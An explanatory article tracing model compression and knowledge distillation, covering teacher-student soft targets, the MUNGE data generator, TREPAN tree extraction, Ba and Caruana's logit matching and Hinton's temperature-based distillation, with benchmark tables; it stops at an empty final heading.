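# Model compression and shallow mimic nets: training small models to copy large ones, 2006 to 2014

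## What is model compression, and why train one model to copy another?

Model compression is a technique for replacing a large, accurate model with a small one that behaves in nearly the same way. The large model produces an answer for each of many inputs, and the small model trains on those answers. The name comes from *Model Compression*, a 2006 paper by Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana used the same technique to ask whether neural networks need to be deep. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean called a close variant distillation, now the better-known name.

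In 2006, the best classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) were often ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of separate models into one. An ensemble tends to be more accurate than its members because they make different mistakes, and the majority outvotes most of them. But using an ensemble means storing every member and running them all on every input. Buciluǎ and colleagues pointed out that this is impractical when there are too many inputs to classify (as at a company like Google), too little storage (as on a handheld organiser), or too little computing power (as in a hearing aid). Their method compressed such ensembles into smaller, faster models, "usually without significant loss in performance".

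Caruana (2007), in a talk also called *Model Compression*, described building these ensembles from models trained with ten different learning methods, including decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The ensembles performed extremely well but were too complex for many applications.

### Teacher, student and soft targets

The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Suppose the task is to classify photographs as cat, dog or truck. Each photograph in the original data has a hard label, the single correct class, written as (1, 0, 0) for a cat.

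A neural network first gives each class a score, called a logit, such as 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k) for each class k by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. Here the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4, so the probabilities are 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. When the student trains on these three probabilities, they are called its soft target. An ensemble teacher can average the probabilities of its members. The inputs that the teacher labels for the student are called the transfer set and can be real or artificial photographs.

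A soft target carries more information than a hard label. Every cat has the same hard label, but the teacher's probabilities differ between a cat that looks like a small dog and one that doesn't. Soft targets also change which predictions minimise the student's error, commonly measured by cross-entropy, −Σ t_k log f_k, where t_k is the target for class k and f_k is the student's probability for it. With the hard label, only the cat term is nonzero, so the error keeps falling as the student's probability for cat approaches 1. With the soft target, the error is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, so being more confident than the teacher increases the error.

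### Copying a function instead of cutting down a network

From the outside, a trained model is just a function: an input goes in and an output comes out. In the notation of Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, the teacher is t(x) and the student is f(x | θ), where θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters. The job is to find the θ that brings f(x | θ) as close as possible to t(x). Training goes in a loop:

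1. Draw a small batch of inputs.
2. Run both teacher and student on them.
3. Measure the gap between their outputs.
4. Adjust θ a little to shrink the gap, and repeat.

Nothing in the loop depends on how the teacher arrives at its outputs, so a thousand decision trees can teach one neural network.

The student is usually much simpler than the teacher and cannot match it on every possible input, but it only needs to match it on the kinds of input it will be used on. A digit classifier, for example, needs to agree with its teacher only on images that look like handwritten digits, which are a minuscule fraction of all possible greyscale images. Training therefore minimises the average gap between student and teacher over a chosen distribution of inputs, and the choice of distribution matters a great deal.

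Pruning is a different way to shrink a model. Optimal brain damage, a method Yann Le Cun and colleagues published in 1990, estimates how much a trained network's error would rise if a given parameter were zero, deletes the parameters that matter least, retrains the rest, and repeats. Papamakarios points out that this can only turn neural networks into neural networks, so it can't replace a mixed collection of trees and support vector machines with a single network. Copying trains a new model, the student, which can be of whatever kind the user wants. Papamakarios requires the student to be differentiable, but only because it is trained by gradient descent. Researchers in the 1990s copied models into decision trees, which are not differentiable.

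The 2006 paper *Model Compression* is about what is now called "distillation", training one model to copy another. "Model compression" now commonly means operations on the original model, such as pruning and quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022), in *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, say roughly that compression mostly stays within one family of models, while distillation crosses between families more easily.

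### Why copying can be easier than learning from data

A small model can do better when trained to copy a large model than when trained on the original labels. This may seem odd, because a small model that can represent a good classifier might be expected to learn one from the original data.

The main reason to train a model to copy a teacher model is that the teacher can label any input, so the number of labels is limited only by how many queries someone is willing to run. Hard labels usually come from people, who are slow and expensive, and a data set has a limited number of them. Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful in fields such as vision and speech, and where they are not, researchers can generate them, as Buciluǎ and colleagues did with a procedure called MUNGE. By Papamakarios's account, they also noted that a network trained on a large set of ensemble-labelled examples has hardly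 any risk of overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

Papamakarios ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of extra inputs from the effect of soft targets. The teacher was an ensemble of 30 neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. It classified 98.67% of the test images correctly. The student was a single network with a tenth as many hidden units as one member of the ensemble. It had about 41,000 parameters, while the whole teacher had about 16 million.

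The small network reached 97.14% accuracy when trained on the hard labels and 97.46% when trained on the teacher's soft targets for the same images, a difference within the margin of error. But the soft targets clearly improved its probabilities, raising the average log probability it gave to the correct digit from −0.182 to −0.110, where zero would be perfect. Papamakarios takes this as a sign that soft targets reduce overfitting.

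The gain in accuracy appeared when images were scarce. With only 6,000 images, the accuracy of the network trained on hard labels fell to 94.43%, and copying the teacher on the same images gave 94.63%. But when Papamakarios fitted a generative model to those 6,000 images and used the teacher to label a stream of new images from it, the student reached 96.64%. On this task, the improvement came mostly from the new inputs, and soft targets alone added little. The comparison somewhat favors copying, because the teacher had trained on all 60,000 labels, which indirectly helped the student.

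Querying the teacher is more useful on some inputs than on others. When the transfer set was pure random noise, the student's accuracy dropped to 91.98%, far worse than the other results on the full data, though still remarkable for a network that had never seen a digit in training.

### Earlier copies, mostly made to be read

Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed an early version of the idea, "born-again trees," in 1996. As Biehler and colleagues describe the method, a technique called smearing produces artificial examples that differ slightly from the training examples. An ensemble of decision trees labels them, and a single new tree is trained on these artificial examples alone. The 2006 method is nearly the same, but it trains a neural network instead of a single tree and uses MUNGE instead of smearing.

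In the same year, Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, extracted a decision tree from a trained neural network to make what it had learned comprehensible. Networks often predicted better than trees, but nobody could read them, and people who rely on a system want to know how it reaches its decisions. Craven and Shavlik stated the function view explicitly. The target is "the function represented by the network", and the network serves as an oracle that answers queries about that function.

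Their algorithm, TREPAN, built a decision tree and used the oracle to label extra examples wherever the training data ran short. Each node of a tree splits the data, so the lower nodes have few examples left and their splits are often poor. To make a new example, TREPAN drew a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping the values consistent with the splits higher up the branch, and took the network's class as the label. One data set covered only 303 heart patients, but TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing any split.

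The table gives test accuracy for the networks, the trees copied from them, and the trees that two conventional algorithms, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, learned from the data. The last column, fidelity, is the share of test cases on which the copied tree agreed with its network.

| Task | Network | TREPAN (copied) | C4.5 (from data) | ID2-of-3 (from data) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
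| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

The trees trained to copy networks beat the conventional ones on all four tasks, and the differences were statistically significant on all but the promoter task. They were also smaller, averaging 10 internal nodes on protein-coding DNA against 155 for C4.5. Some of the advantage may come from TREPAN growing trees in a different order and allowing more complex splits than C4.5, but ID2-of-3 uses the same kind of split and still did worse. The copies did not match the networks on any task. They learned only from the class the network chose, without its probabilities as soft targets.

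Pedro Domingos studied the remaining combination, an ensemble copied into a readable set of rules, in two 1997 papers, *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples Via Multiple Models* and *Learning Multiple Models without Sacrificing Comprehensibility*. A fuller journal article by Domingos (1998) tested a method called CMM. The teacher was an ensemble built by bagging, which trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and combines the results. CMM generated a large number of artificial examples, labelled them with the ensemble, added the original examples, and ran the same rule learner on the combined set. Over 26 data sets, the single rule set kept on average 60% of the accuracy that bagging had gained. For example, if an ordinary rule set scored 80% and the ensemble 85%, the copy would score about 83%. The copy was typically two to six times as complex as an ordinary rule set,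 and the number of artificial examples controlled the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

All of these students were trees or rules. Buciluǎ and colleagues instead used a neural network, which is no easier to interpret than an ensemble but can be small, fast and flexible enough to approximate its teacher closely. The purpose had shifted from understanding a model to running it with less memory and computation.

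### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

In *Deep Learning* (2019), a history of his own laboratory with updates up to 2026, Jürgen Schmidhuber traces distillation back to work from 1991. In his account, a student network can take over a teacher network's knowledge by learning to imitate its behaviour, while also retraining on what it learned before so as not to forget it. He called this "collapsing" or "compressing" one network into another.

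*Adaptive History Compression for Learning to Divide and Conquer* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a system of two recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry an internal state. The "automatizer" receives every input and is trained to predict the next one. Only the inputs it fails to predict go on to the "chunker", which therefore receives a much shorter sequence and can more easily connect events that are far apart. The automatizer is also trained to predict the chunker's internal state and outputs. As it gets better at this, it learns the long-range connections itself, fewer inputs reach the chunker, and ideally the chunker becomes unnecessary.

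Josef Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, tested the system on a task in which the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence for 20 more steps. A conventional recurrent network had not learned the task after a million training sequences. The two-network system learned it in all 17 runs, and in 13 of them it needed fewer than 5,000 sequences. However, limited computer time prevented a systematic search for settings that might have helped the conventional network.

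As in model compression, one network (the automatizer) trains on the numerical outputs of another (the chunker), which can then be discarded. These outputs are closer to soft targets than TREPAN's class labels are. But the two networks learn at the same time from the same stream of data, whereas in model compression the teacher is finished before it labels a transfer set. The automatizer also copies the chunker's hidden units as well as its outputs. The aim was to learn across long time lags, not to save space, and in the experiment each network had one hidden unit, so the student was no smaller than the teacher. The terms "teacher" and "student" were applied to these networks later; in the 1991 paper, "teacher" means the outside source of correct answers. Schmidhuber has a good claim to an early case of one neural network learning to imitate another, but Breiman and Shang's trees are a closer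 precedent for the 2006 method, in which a finished model of any kind labels as many inputs as one likes for a smaller model.

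## How did the 2006 method work without extra data?

The ensemble could label any number of examples for the small network, but small tables of data rarely come with extra rows. So Buciluǎ and colleagues generated artificial rows from the ones they had. This account of their method is based on the paper's abstract and later descriptions.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a large ensemble on the labelled data, mixing many kinds of model.
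2. Collect unlabelled examples or, if there are none, generate a large number of artificial ones.
3. Run the ensemble on every example and record the probability it gives.
4. Train a small neural network to output the same probabilities, minimising the squared error.

According to *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2020), the 2006 work covered only binary tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has a disease. The target is a single number, the probability of "yes". If the ensemble gives 0.8 and the student gives 0.7, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. A task with more than two classes needs a separate student for each class, which reduces the saving in size.

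Ba and Caruana wrote in 2014 that the small networks from 2006 had about 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. The claim in the 2006 abstract is similarly qualified, so some of the small networks presumably lost accuracy.

### MUNGE, step by step

MUNGE makes new rows by mixing each row with its nearest neighbour. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post, includes a Python version for tables of continuous attributes, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The user chooses two settings, a probability p and a number s that controls the noise. One pass goes like this:

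1. Copy the table, leaving out the labels.
2. Take an example e and find its nearest neighbour e′ in the copy.
3. For each attribute a, with probability p, replace e_a with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean e′_a and standard deviation |e_a − e′_a|/s. Do the same in reverse, replacing e′_a with a draw centred on the old e_a. Otherwise leave both values alone.
4. Move on to the next example, until the end of the copy.

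Each pass produces an artificial table the same size as the original, and the user can run any number of passes. An example can change several times in one pass, because it may also be the nearest neighbour of other examples.

If e = (0.20, 0.60), e′ = (0.30, 0.50) and s = 2, the two examples differ by 0.10 in each attribute, so every draw has a standard deviation of 0.10/2 = 0.05. If MUNGE redraws the first attribute, e gets a value centred on 0.30 and e′ one centred on 0.20. If it redraws the second, e gets a value centred on 0.50 and e′ one centred on 0.60. If MUNGE redraws only the first attribute and the draws are 0.33 and 0.18, the new examples are (0.33, 0.60) and (0.18, 0.50). Both are new but close to rows already in the table, and the ensemble can now label them.

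If MUNGE had redrawn both attributes, the two examples would have roughly swapped values, adding little to the table. New combinations come from redrawing some attributes and keeping others, so p should be neither too high nor too low. With s = 10, the standard deviation would be only 0.01, and MUNGE would do little more than swap values between neighbours. According to *Model Compression and MUNGE*, the artificial data are very sensitive to both p and s.

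The noise depends on how far apart neighbouring examples are, so the changes are small where examples are crowded together. When two neighbours share a value, the standard deviation is zero and the value does not change, so a pixel that is black in every image of a digit stays black.

Buciluǎ and colleagues also tried generating examples with a Naive Bayes model, which did worse, according to Papamakarios. Naive Bayes treats attributes as independent within each group of examples. Suppose that in one group the two attributes each range from 0 to 0.80 and always add up to 0.80, as they do in e and e′ above. A Naive Bayes generator can still draw two high values or two low values, producing rows unlike any in the data. MUNGE also breaks the pattern (0.33 + 0.60 = 0.93), but usually by no more than the distance between neighbours.

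### Why the inputs should be realistic

Fakoor and colleagues put the trade-off between the number of artificial inputs and their realism into a formula. Let f be the teacher, g the student, p the distribution of real inputs, q the distribution of artificial ones, and m the number of artificial inputs. D(f, g, p) is the average gap between teacher and student on real inputs, on a scale where no single gap exceeds 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

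D(f, g, p) ≤ D_emp + √((V − log δ)/m) + ‖p − q‖₁

D_emp is the average gap on the m artificial inputs, which training reduces. The square root is the sampling error. It accounts for the possibility that the student matches its teacher less well on other inputs from the same generator than on those m. V is larger for more flexible students. The last term, ‖p − q‖₁, is the total difference between the real and artificial distributions. It is 0 for a perfect generator and 2 for one that never produces anything like a real input.

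Suppose V − log δ is 10. The sampling error is then 0.1 with 1,000 artificial inputs and 0.01 with 100,000. But if ‖p − q‖₁ is 0.05, it stays at 0.05 no matter how many inputs the generator makes, so past some point only a better generator reduces the error further.

The formula also explains why reusing the teacher's training data for the student is wasteful. A shortage of data then limits both what the teacher learns from the examples and how well the student learns the teacher's behaviour from the same few points. Artificial inputs help the student copy the teacher more closely, but they can't improve the teacher.

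This upper bound can be very loose. Random noise looks nothing like handwritten digits, so ‖p − q‖₁ is close to 2 and the bound is useless, because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. Yet Papamakarios's digit classifier scored 92.0% after copying its teacher on noise alone. With a tenth as much noise it scored 85.0%, so more data helped even when it was unrealistic. When trained on images from a generator fitted to the full training set, the classifier scored 97.6%, about the same as with real images.

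To get more information from each input, Papamakarios also trained the student to match the derivatives of the teacher's outputs instead of the outputs themselves. These derivatives measure how the outputs change when each of the 784 pixels changes slightly. With only 6,000 real images, this raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.4%, nearly as much as adding generated images did. With all 60,000 images, it did worse than matching the outputs. It also requires a teacher with useful derivatives, which rules out ensembles containing decision trees, such as those used in 2006.

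### How MUNGE did in later tests

*Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Fusi and Mackey, 2018) compared MUNGE with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial examples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those examples from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the artificial examples look realistic.

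The teacher was a random forest of 500 decision trees and the student was a single tree. There were nine artificial rows for every real one. The tasks were to detect Higgs bosons in physics data, gamma rays in telescope readings (MAGIC), and web pages of lasting interest (Evergreen). The figures below are accuracy for Higgs and AUC for the other two. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

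| Data set and training rows | Teacher | Student without teacher | Copying on training data | Copying on MUNGE data | Copying on GAN data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, 1,000 | 66.4% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Higgs, 100,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| MAGIC, 10,000 | 0.935 | 0.785 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| Evergreen, 5,000 | 0.889 | 0.731 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.882 |

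(For the GAN on the larger Higgs set, Liu and colleagues give 69.6% in their table but 68.5% in their text. It is the best student result either way.)

In every row of the table, MUNGE beat copying the teacher on the training data, and the GAN beat MUNGE, even though the table shows MUNGE at its best settings. The benefit of artificial rows varied a lot. On MAGIC, copying the teacher's probabilities for the existing rows raised AUC by 0.110, and switching to MUNGE rows added only 0.014. On the larger Higgs set, copying on existing rows gained just 0.6 points, while MUNGE gained another 2.2 and the GAN another six or seven.

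The artificial rows were useful because the teacher labelled them. When Liu and colleagues trained students on MAGIC with the same kind of GAN data but no teacher, AUC fell or barely rose. A GAN may produce a plausible telescope reading, but nobody knows whether a gamma ray caused it. The teacher's output for that reading is easy to obtain, and that output is what the student has to copy.

Fakoor and colleagues got a different ranking from a broader test on 30 data sets. Their own method, FAST-DAD, uses Gibbs sampling. It starts from a real row and redraws one attribute at a time from that attribute's distribution given all the others, as estimated by a neural network. They point out that MUNGE amounts to a few steps of Gibbs sampling that use near neighbours instead of an estimated distribution.

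AutoGluon, an automated system, built the teachers, which were ensembles that often contained more than 100 models. For each data set, Fakoor and colleagues trained one neural network and three kinds of tree ensemble as students and kept the one that did best on validation data. They added as many as ten artificial rows for each real row. The table gives average accuracy for classification and the percentage of variation explained for regression (predicting a number).

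| Training method | Regression | Binary | Multiclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 88.63 | 82.85 | 80.80 |
| Copying on the original rows only | 88.49 | 83.89 | 81.39 |
| GAN rows | 88.65 | 83.17 | 82.26 |
| MUNGE rows, hard labels from the teacher | 88.99 | 83.57 | 81.04 |
| MUNGE rows, soft targets | 88.88 | 83.72 | 82.80 |
| FAST-DAD, one round of sampling | 89.35 | 84.21 | 82.88 |
| Teacher | 90.10 | 84.40 | 83.84 |

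Here MUNGE beat the GAN on all three kinds of task. The two studies used different GANs, data and students, so neither shows which generator is better in general. For regression, the two MUNGE rows describe the same method but differ by 0.11, so small differences in the table mean little. By that standard, FAST-DAD and MUNGE tied on multiclass tasks.

The binary column shows weak results for the 2006 method, which handled only binary tasks. Copying on the original rows, with no artificial data, did slightly better than MUNGE, and neither was clearly better than using no teacher (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13). MUNGE's two-point gain on multiclass tasks was much clearer (p = 0.007), but most of it disappeared when the teacher supplied hard labels. However, MUNGE helped neural networks much more than tree-based students, and Buciluǎ and colleagues were training neural networks.

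More rounds of Gibbs sampling made the artificial rows more varied but less realistic, and accuracy was generally best after one or a few rounds. FAST-DAD failed to beat ordinary training only on data sets where the ensemble was no better than the best single model.

### Copying tabular foundation models

Since 2022, tabular foundation models have been available as a new kind of teacher for tables. These are large networks pretrained on many data sets, often synthetic ones. Such a network takes the whole labelled table and the new row as input and predicts without further training. It is accurate but slow, because it has to process the table at prediction time. Users face the same problem as in 2006, with one huge network in place of an ensemble.

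Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced an engine that converts such a model into a small neural network or tree ensemble for a particular data set. On the company's own benchmark of tables with up to 10,000 rows, the converted models outperformed conventional tree ensembles tuned for an hour. The engine is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether it generates extra rows as MUNGE does.

Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) kept the engine in *TabPFN-3* and reported predictions in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. They also made the full model faster by processing the training table once and storing the result. On a high-end graphics processor, the full model then takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row in batches of 100. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) includes a variant up to three times as fast as TabPFN-3. These speeds weaken the case for copying where such hardware is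 available, but copying is still useful on ordinary processors or where regulators insist on familiar kinds of model.

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on 153 data sets. The students were mostly boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The method generated no extra rows, which caused a problem specific to these teachers. The teacher receives the training labels as input, so for a training row it returns the label, with over 99.9% of the probability on the correct class. The soft target is then no more informative than the hard label.

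The solution is out-of-fold labelling, which splits the table into five parts and labels each part with a teacher trained only on the other four, so that no row's own label can influence its soft target.

The best teacher averaged an AUC of 0.908 and took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor. A student built with XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program, averaged 0.882 and took 1.9 milliseconds on a single processor core. Across all teacher-student pairs, the student ran 38 to 860 times as fast as the teacher.

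But CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, averaged 0.876 without a teacher and took 1.2 milliseconds. Copying therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between CatBoost and the teacher. The student beat CatBoost on 51% of the data sets, though its wins were about twice as large as its losses. Tanna and colleagues describe CatBoost as tuned, but they used one fixed configuration for every task, so proper tuning might shrink the student's advantage.

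The gain came almost entirely from tables with few features, averaging 0.011 on tables with up to 21 features and 0.001 on wider ones. Copying hurt performance on a data set of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, where the student scored 0.950, compared with 0.972 for the teacher and 0.978 for CatBoost. In a small test on five binary data sets, neural-network students did better with the original hard labels than with the full soft-target method, scoring 0.863 against 0.829.

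Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) brought back artificial rows in *GEAR*. Their student first copies the teacher on these rows, then trains on the real rows with both the true labels and out-of-fold predictions. On binary tasks, small neural networks trained this way scored 1.8 to 2.0 AUC points (hundredths) higher than the same networks trained without a teacher. Copying the teacher on real rows alone gave almost no average gain on binary tasks, and on multiclass tasks the networks did about a point worse than they did without a teacher.

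Qin and colleagues derived a bound much like the FAST-DAD one. Its sampling error shrinks as 1/√M for M generated rows, but more rows don't reduce the error caused by unrealistic generated data. Going from one generated row per real row to ten raised AUC by 0.98 points on binary tasks and 0.86 on multiclass tasks, while going from ten to forty added only 0.29 and 0.17. These results roughly fit the bound. If gains followed the 1/√M term alone, the first gain would be about four times the second, and the measured ratios are 3.4 for binary tasks and 5.1 for multiclass tasks.

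Generated rows were riskier for tree students. With TabPFN-3 as the teacher, boosted trees trained only on generated rows scored 2.6 to 2.7 points lower on binary tasks than trees trained the ordinary way. After further training on the real rows, they scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than the ordinarily trained trees.

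## Why match logits, and how does that differ from distillation?

The students of 2006 learned to reproduce an ensemble's probabilities. Eight years later, Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow networks to reproduce a deep teacher's logits. Their loss is

L = 1/(2T) · Σ ‖g(x) − z‖²

Here z is the teacher's list of logits for an input x, g(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all T examples in the transfer set (this T is a count, not a temperature). For each example, the loss adds up the squared differences between the student's and teacher's logits across all classes. The student is trained without the original labels.

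Ba and Caruana argue for this loss with the example of a teacher whose logits for three classes are [10, 20, 30]. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.000045 and 0.99995, which nearly erases the first two classes. Suppose a student swaps the first two logits and outputs [20, 10, 30]. The KL divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k), measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q. It differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so training on either gives the same student. For this mistake the KL divergence is 0.00045, while the logit loss is ½(10² + 10²) = 100. Training on probabilities therefore barely penalizes a student for ranking unlikely classes differently from the teacher.

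Ba and Caruana report, without giving figures, that the logit loss worked better than both KL divergence and squared error on probabilities. They call it a key technique behind their results.

### Does the softmax lose information?

In their second example, the teacher outputs logits of [−10, 0, 10] for another input. These give the same probabilities as [10, 20, 30], but Ba and Caruana say the teacher "models the two cases very differently" and count the difference as information lost in the softmax.

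But the two sets of logits differ only by 20 in every class. Adding a constant c to all logits multiplies every exp(z_k) by exp(c), which cancels when the softmax divides by the sum, so the prediction never changes. The softmax removes only this shared offset. The logarithm of each probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all classes, so the log probabilities keep the 10-point gaps in [10, 20, 30]. The problem in the first example is that the loss gives very little weight to small probabilities.

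The shared constant probably reveals little about what the teacher has learned, either. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, note that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. Probabilities and targets both sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero. They conclude that the mean logit keeps its initial value, which is close to zero on average with the usual random starting weights. This is slightly too strong, because changes in the hidden layers can still move the mean. But cross-entropy doesn't depend on the mean logit, so a difference between a mean of 0 and a mean of 20 would be largely accidental.

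Matching logits can heavily penalise differences that don't affect the student's predictions. If the teacher outputs [10, 20, 30] and the student [−10, 0, 10], their predictions are identical, but the logit loss is ½(3 × 20²) = 600, six times the loss for swapping the teacher's first two logits. Ba and Caruana found that normalising the teacher's logits helped slightly, but they centred each class across the training set, which doesn't remove shifts that vary between examples.

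### Why a student can beat the same network trained on labels

Besides the extra inputs that a teacher can label, Ba and Caruana give four reasons why its outputs can be better training targets than the original labels:

1. **Corrected label errors.** The teacher may not reproduce some of the mistakes in the labels. In their speech data, an automatic procedure had assigned the labels and got some wrong.
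2. **Simpler targets.** Where the true relation between inputs and classes is too complicated to learn from the available examples, the teacher provides a smoother version of it.
3. **Information about all classes.** In the speech data, a hard label has a single nonzero value among 183 classes. The teacher gives most classes a nonzero value and can spread its probability over several of them when an example is difficult.
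4. **No dependence on unseen features.** A doctor's diagnosis may rest on an examination that nobody recorded in the table. The teacher's outputs depend only on the recorded features, so the student can in principle reproduce them. Ba and Caruana added this reason after their first draft.

They describe all four as forms of regularisation (ways to reduce overfitting), but did not test them separately. Only the third needs soft targets or logits. A teacher that returned only its chosen class could still correct errors, simplify the targets and remove the influence of unseen features.

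### What distillation changed

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, kept the softmax but divided the logits by a temperature T before applying it. At T = 10, a teacher with logits [10, 20, 30] gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the less likely classes also affect the cross-entropy. The student is trained at the same temperature and then used at T = 1. Where correct labels were available, they added a second term, the ordinary cross-entropy with those labels, usually at a much lower weight. A small student can't match the soft targets exactly, and they found it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

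"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. The student, with two hidden layers of 800 units, made 146 errors when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The teacher had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels and the student had not, so the student gained some of the benefit of those shifts through the soft targets.

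Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. It still recognised 87% of the test 3s, and 98.6% after they raised its bias towards answering "3". They chose the size of that correction on the test set, which inflates the second figure. The first figure is still good evidence for Ba and Caruana's third reason, because hard labels for the other nine digits contain no information about what a 3 looks like.

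### At high temperature, distillation becomes logit matching

Let v be the teacher's logits, z the student's, p and q their softened probabilities, and N the number of classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy C on each student logit is

∂C/∂z_i = (q_i − p_i)/T

The result follows in three steps:

1. If T is much larger than the logits, then z_i/T is small and exp(z_i/T) ≈ 1 + z_i/T. So q_i ≈ (1 + z_i/T)/(N + Σ z_j/T), and p_i has the same form with v in place of z.
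2. If both sets of logits have zero mean, the sums in the denominators vanish, leaving q_i − p_i ≈ (z_i − v_i)/(NT).
3. Dividing by T gives ∂C/∂z_i ≈ (z_i − v_i)/(NT²).

The gradient of ½(z_i − v_i)² is z_i − v_i, so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in scale. The soft-target gradient shrinks as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-target term by T² when they combine it with the hard-label term.

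The table shows the gradients, multiplied by T², for a teacher with logits [−10, 0, 10] and a student with logits [−8, 1, 7]. Both sets of logits have zero mean. A positive gradient means that training lowers the student's logit.

| Class | Teacher | Student | Gap | Gradient at T = 1 | Gradient at T = 100 | High-temperature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −8 | 2 | 0.0000003 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
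| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | −3 | −0.0024 | −1.03 | −1.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the gap for class 1 is twice the gap for class 2, but its gradient is about 8,000 times smaller. At a temperature of 100, the gradients are roughly proportional to the gaps, as in logit matching.

The zero-mean condition matters because distillation ignores the shared constant and logit matching doesn't. If the teacher's logits were [10, 20, 30], the distillation gradients in the table would stay the same, while logit matching would push all three student logits upwards. In general, distillation at high temperature compares each logit after subtracting its own network's mean. Chen and colleagues show that equal means are enough for the two methods to agree, even if the means aren't zero. (For unequal means, they print the correction with the wrong sign. With their sign the gradients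 would not sum to zero, as their own proof requires.)

### Are very negative logits noise?

Distillation at a lower temperature gives much less weight to very negative logits, and Hinton and colleagues argue that this may be an advantage. The teacher's training hardly constrains these logits. If class 3 is correct in the example above, moving the teacher's first logit from −10 to −15 changes its training error by about two billionths. The exact value could therefore be mostly noise, and matching it would waste the student's capacity. Hinton and colleagues accept that very negative logits might also carry useful knowledge, and they say that which effect dominates is an empirical question.

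The evidence comes from MNIST students of different sizes. With 300 or more units in each of the two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures from 2.5 to 4 did significantly better than higher or lower ones. This suggests that a very small student does better when it ignores the most negative logits. That could be because those logits are noise, or because the student has too few units to learn the accurate details they contain.

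### From "compression" and "mimic" to "distillation"

Ba and Caruana called their technique "model compression" and the student a "mimic model", though they also used the terms "teacher" and "student". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean already used "distill" in *Dark knowledge*, an undated set of slides. They compared the training data to a planet, the ensemble to paydirt and the small model to gold. "Dark knowledge" was their name for the information about unlikely classes in softened outputs. The 2015 paper presented distillation as a more general solution than matching logits.

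That paper credits logit matching to "Caruana and his collaborators", but the only Caruana paper in its reference list is from 2006. According to Fakoor and colleagues, the 2006 student models were trained to match probabilities. Logit matching fits the description of Ba and Caruana's 2014 paper, which the list omits. Chen and colleagues repeat the mix-up when they call the 2006 technique "logits matching".

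Some writers now use "distillation" for work that predates the term. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, write that the 2006 paper introduced "knowledge distillation", whereas Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, date the idea to 2006 and its formulation as knowledge distillation to 2015. The use of "logits" has changed too. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), "logits distillation" means minimising the KL divergence between softmax outputs, which is the loss that Ba and Caruana rejected in favour of matching logits.

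### Which loss works better?

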